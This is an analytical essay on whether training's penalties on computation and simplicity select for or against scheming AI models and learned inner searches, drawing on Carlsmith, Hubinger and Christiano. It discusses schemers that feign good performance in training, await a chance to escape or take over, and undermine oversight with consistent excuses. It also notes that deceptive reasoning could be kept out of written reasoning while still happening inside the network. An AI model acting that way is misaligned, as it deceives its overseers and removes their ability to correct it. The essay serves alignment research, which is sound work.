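In the earlier essay *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Hubinger argues from double descent that if a larger and a smaller network both fit the training data perfectly and the larger one generalizes better, the larger one has probably learned a simpler function. Extra computation would then allow simpler algorithms, and penalizing computation more heavily would push training towards more complicated ones. One commenter objects that double descent appears only when training continues far longer than necessary. With early stopping, performance improves steadily with size, which gives less reason to think that larger networks learn simpler functions.

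### What deception would cost

The common-rate argument also applies to scheming, in which a model performs well in training in order to gain power later. According to Carlsmith, a schemer must work out that good performance serves its long-term goal and keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over. It may also try to undermine human oversight, which would require plausible excuses and a consistent story. If other models can earn the same reward without this extra reasoning, a penalty on computation disfavors schemers.

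Against this, a schemer may have a simpler goal. Almost any long-term goal gives a reason to scheme, so training could pick whichever is easiest to represent. Carlsmith compares the two effects with rough figures:

- **Computation:** A network with 1,000 layers might perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence. If deciding to cooperate with training took ten of them, it would use about 0.1% of the available computation.
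- **Complexity:** A concept such as honesty might take at most a million parameters to represent. In a model with a trillion parameters, leaving it out of the goal would save at most 0.0001%.

On these figures, scheming would have an overall advantage only if saving 1% of the parameters were worth at least as much as saving 1,000% of the computation. The real saving in parameters may be smaller still, because a schemer also needs to understand honesty to imitate it. If the model already contains the concept, its goal needs only something like a pointer to it. Carlsmith suggests that a pointer to one of 2^50 concepts might take 50 parameters. The same percentage saving would then have to be worth 20 million times as much in parameters as in computation, instead of a thousand times.

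These figures are guesses, and Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". It assumes that the model can't start on its task until it has finished deciding to cooperate. If it can do both in parallel, the extra reasoning may not delay the task at all. Hubinger objects that a model with memory could reach the conclusion once, store it, and look it up afterwards. Carlsmith replies that storing a conclusion takes up space much as a goal does, so caching reduces computation but adds complexity. Training might even keep the stored conclusion and discard the goal that led to it.

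Developers could put deceptive reasoning at a greater disadvantage by giving models less time, making them plan in writing that people can read, or setting traps that are harder to recognise. It is uncertain whether they could do this without making the models much less capable. The saving from avoiding such reasoning is also tiny compared with other influences on training. Carlsmith notes that a saving of 0.1% could easily be outweighed by factors such as when training stops or how much space a model has for written reasoning.

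### Searches inside the learned algorithm

If an algorithm searches for other programs, a penalty on its total running time applies to the whole search, but the search can use a different rule to choose its result. The penalty therefore doesn't necessarily determine what kind of program the algorithm ends up running.

Christiano illustrates this with a simplified example. Suppose we want a program with some property that is easy to state and quick to check. A 1,000-bit program has the property, but takes 2^2000 steps to run (an unrealistic number that keeps the arithmetic easy). Now suppose we use a prior that penalizes running time less than the speed prior does, adding one bit of penalty each time the running time quadruples. The program's total penalty is then 1,000 + 2,000/2 = 2,000 bits.

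A very short program can find the long one by brute force. It tries about 2^1000 candidates for up to 2^2000 steps each, or 2^3000 steps in total. Its description is short enough to ignore, and its time counts as 3,000/2 = 1,500 bits. The search therefore has a lower total than the program it finds.

| | Description in bits | Steps | Cost if time doubling costs 1 bit | Cost if it costs half a bit |
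|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program itself | 1,000 | 2^2000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Search for the program | about 0 | 2^3000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

The ordinary speed prior penalizes a program and a brute-force search for that program equally. Each extra bit in the target program doubles the search time, and the added time penalty exactly cancels the saving in description length. If the prior penalizes time any less than this, it selects a search, and the search's own tradeoff between length and time determines which program runs. Christiano concludes that, when the desired property is simple, the speed prior's penalty on time is the lowest that makes sense. A lower penalty leaves the choice to an inner process that penalizes time more.

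Better search methods increase the effective weight of time relative to description length. If a local search could find a 1,000-bit program in 2^500 steps, the speed prior would penalize the search by 500 bits, compared with at least 1,000 for writing the program out. Each doubling of the search time would then produce two bits of program instead of one, so the relative weight of time would double.

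Hubinger worries about the opposite outcome, in which a speed penalty leads to an inner search that favours simplicity. A search can finish fastest by settling for a working algorithm that is easy to find, which won't necessarily be the fastest to run. Easily found algorithms are likely to be simple, and Hubinger thinks that simple algorithms are more likely to be deceptive. He adds that simplicity priors may have the same problem, since the simplest search needn't use the same standard of simplicity as the prior that selected it. Both arguments undermine the idea that training and the inner search trade off speed, accuracy and simplicity at a common rate. The inner search as a whole can be a good tradeoff by training's standards even if the program it returns would not be.

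It isn't clear that training produces such searches. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) argues that it mostly doesn't, because an ordinary network can do only a fixed amount of computation. Its example is a network limited to 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Searching through many candidates would use up computation that could go to good rules of thumb instead. A search is short to describe, but the essay argues that gradient descent probably doesn't reward short descriptions strongly enough to compensate. It makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as finding a way through random mazes.

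The disagreement is partly about the definition of search. The essay counts an algorithm as a search only to the extent that it evaluates many candidates, while John Wentworth, in the comments, includes any method for solving a wide range of problems. People solving hard problems spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies and evaluate few complete solutions, so they are searching by Wentworth's definition but hardly by the essay's.

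A network's structure also affects how compactly it can encode a search. Loops shorten a program but not the equivalent circuit, and a commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* points out that this makes search harder to encode compactly in a basic feedforward network. The network uses each weight only once per input, so training would have to learn a separate set of weights for every pass through the search's loop. Recurrent networks avoid this by reusing their weights in sequence. So do language models when they reason in writing, because each token they write becomes input for the next pass through the same weights.

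### Where a price on speed could come from

Most of these arguments assume that training penalizes computation. Training a network of fixed size doesn't do this directly, because each pass takes the same number of operations whatever the weights are.

Scarcity can make a resource valuable even without an explicit penalty for using it. In the example with 30 units, which had no such penalty, a unit was worth 0.01 because another part could use it. If neither part could benefit from more than 12 units, 6 of the 30 would be left over and a marginal unit would be worth nothing. A useless part could then take up to 6 units without raising the loss. The common rate is therefore zero wherever a resource is plentiful, and a rate of zero rules out very little.

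Some resources can also be scarcer than others. Suppose a network has 100 layers and its main task needs 60 of them in sequence. A separate procedure that needs 40 layers can run alongside the task, using some of the network's width without delaying anything. If the task has to wait for the procedure's result, the two together use all 100 layers, leaving none for a further step in either. How much a piece of reasoning constrains the rest of the computation therefore depends on where it occurs as well as on how many operations it takes.

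For language models that reason at length, training can penalise computation more explicitly by penalising the number of tokens they write. Even then, the penalty per token may vary, as it did with the Kimi team's length penalty, and computation within each forward pass is not penalised. Such a penalty could discourage a model from writing out a deceptive plan without discouraging the same reasoning inside the network.

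It is equally hard to say how heavily training penalizes complexity. Carlsmith thinks the most convincing reason for a preference for simplicity is again scarcity, since an algorithm that needs fewer parameters leaves more for other uses. The preference may also come from the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, 2025) cites experiments on untrained networks showing that architecture alone can explain a bias towards simple functions, and describes ReLU units as apparently critical to it. Such a bias exists before training, so it needn't reflect an optimal tradeoff between simplicity and loss on a particular task.

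Simplicity in these explanations may mean smoothness rather than a short description. One reader draws this distinction in the comments on *Inductive biases stick around*. A tall square wave, for example, is easy to describe but not smooth. Penalizing the squared norm of the weights makes a function smoother but doesn't necessarily shorten its description, whereas storing the weights with fewer digits only shortens the description. If training favours smooth functions, the short description of a schemer or an inner search is little evidence that training will favour it.

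### Parts that don't earn the common rate

An optimal network can include a part of an algorithm that lowers the loss by less per unit than the common marginal rate, if that part works only as a whole. Suppose the network with 30 units could also use a part that needs exactly 10 units to work and lowers the loss by 0.2. Adding it leaves 20 units for the original two parts, which raises their combined loss from 0.3 to 0.45. The total loss still falls by 0.05, so the new part should be included. But it lowers the loss by only 0.02 per unit, while a marginal unit in the other two parts lowers it by 0.0225.

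The common rate therefore applies strictly only to parts that can grow or shrink a little at a time. For an indivisible part, there is a weaker test of whether removing it entirely and making the best use of its capacity would raise the loss. Even this test applies only to the best possible network. Training may never find a useful part if its first nine units bring no benefit, and it may keep a poor algorithm if switching to a better one means crossing a barrier.

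Coming close to the optimum doesn't make the rates equal either. With 12 units in the first part and 18 in the second, the loss is about 0.306, which is 2% above the minimum, but a marginal unit reduces the loss about 78% more in the second part than in the first. The loss changes slowly near its minimum, so a network can be almost as accurate as possible while its capacity is noticeably misallocated. Training that stops early, or whose result depends on the path it took, could leave much larger differences.

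Parts that use very few resources can survive almost regardless of what they do. In the same example, a useless part that takes a hundredth of a unit raises the loss by only about 0.0001, which random variation between training batches could easily hide. A part that becomes active only in situations absent from training may be even harder to remove, because what it does in those situations doesn't affect the training loss, and only its complexity counts against it.

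Smooth tradeoffs would limit large mechanisms more tightly than the small components that direct them. A network would be unlikely to keep an elaborate second world model that never improved its answers, if capacity was scarce and training could remove it gradually. A goal may need much less capacity. If Carlsmith is right that choosing a goal can take as few as 50 parameters once the network has the relevant concepts, two networks that use nearly the same resources could have very different goals.
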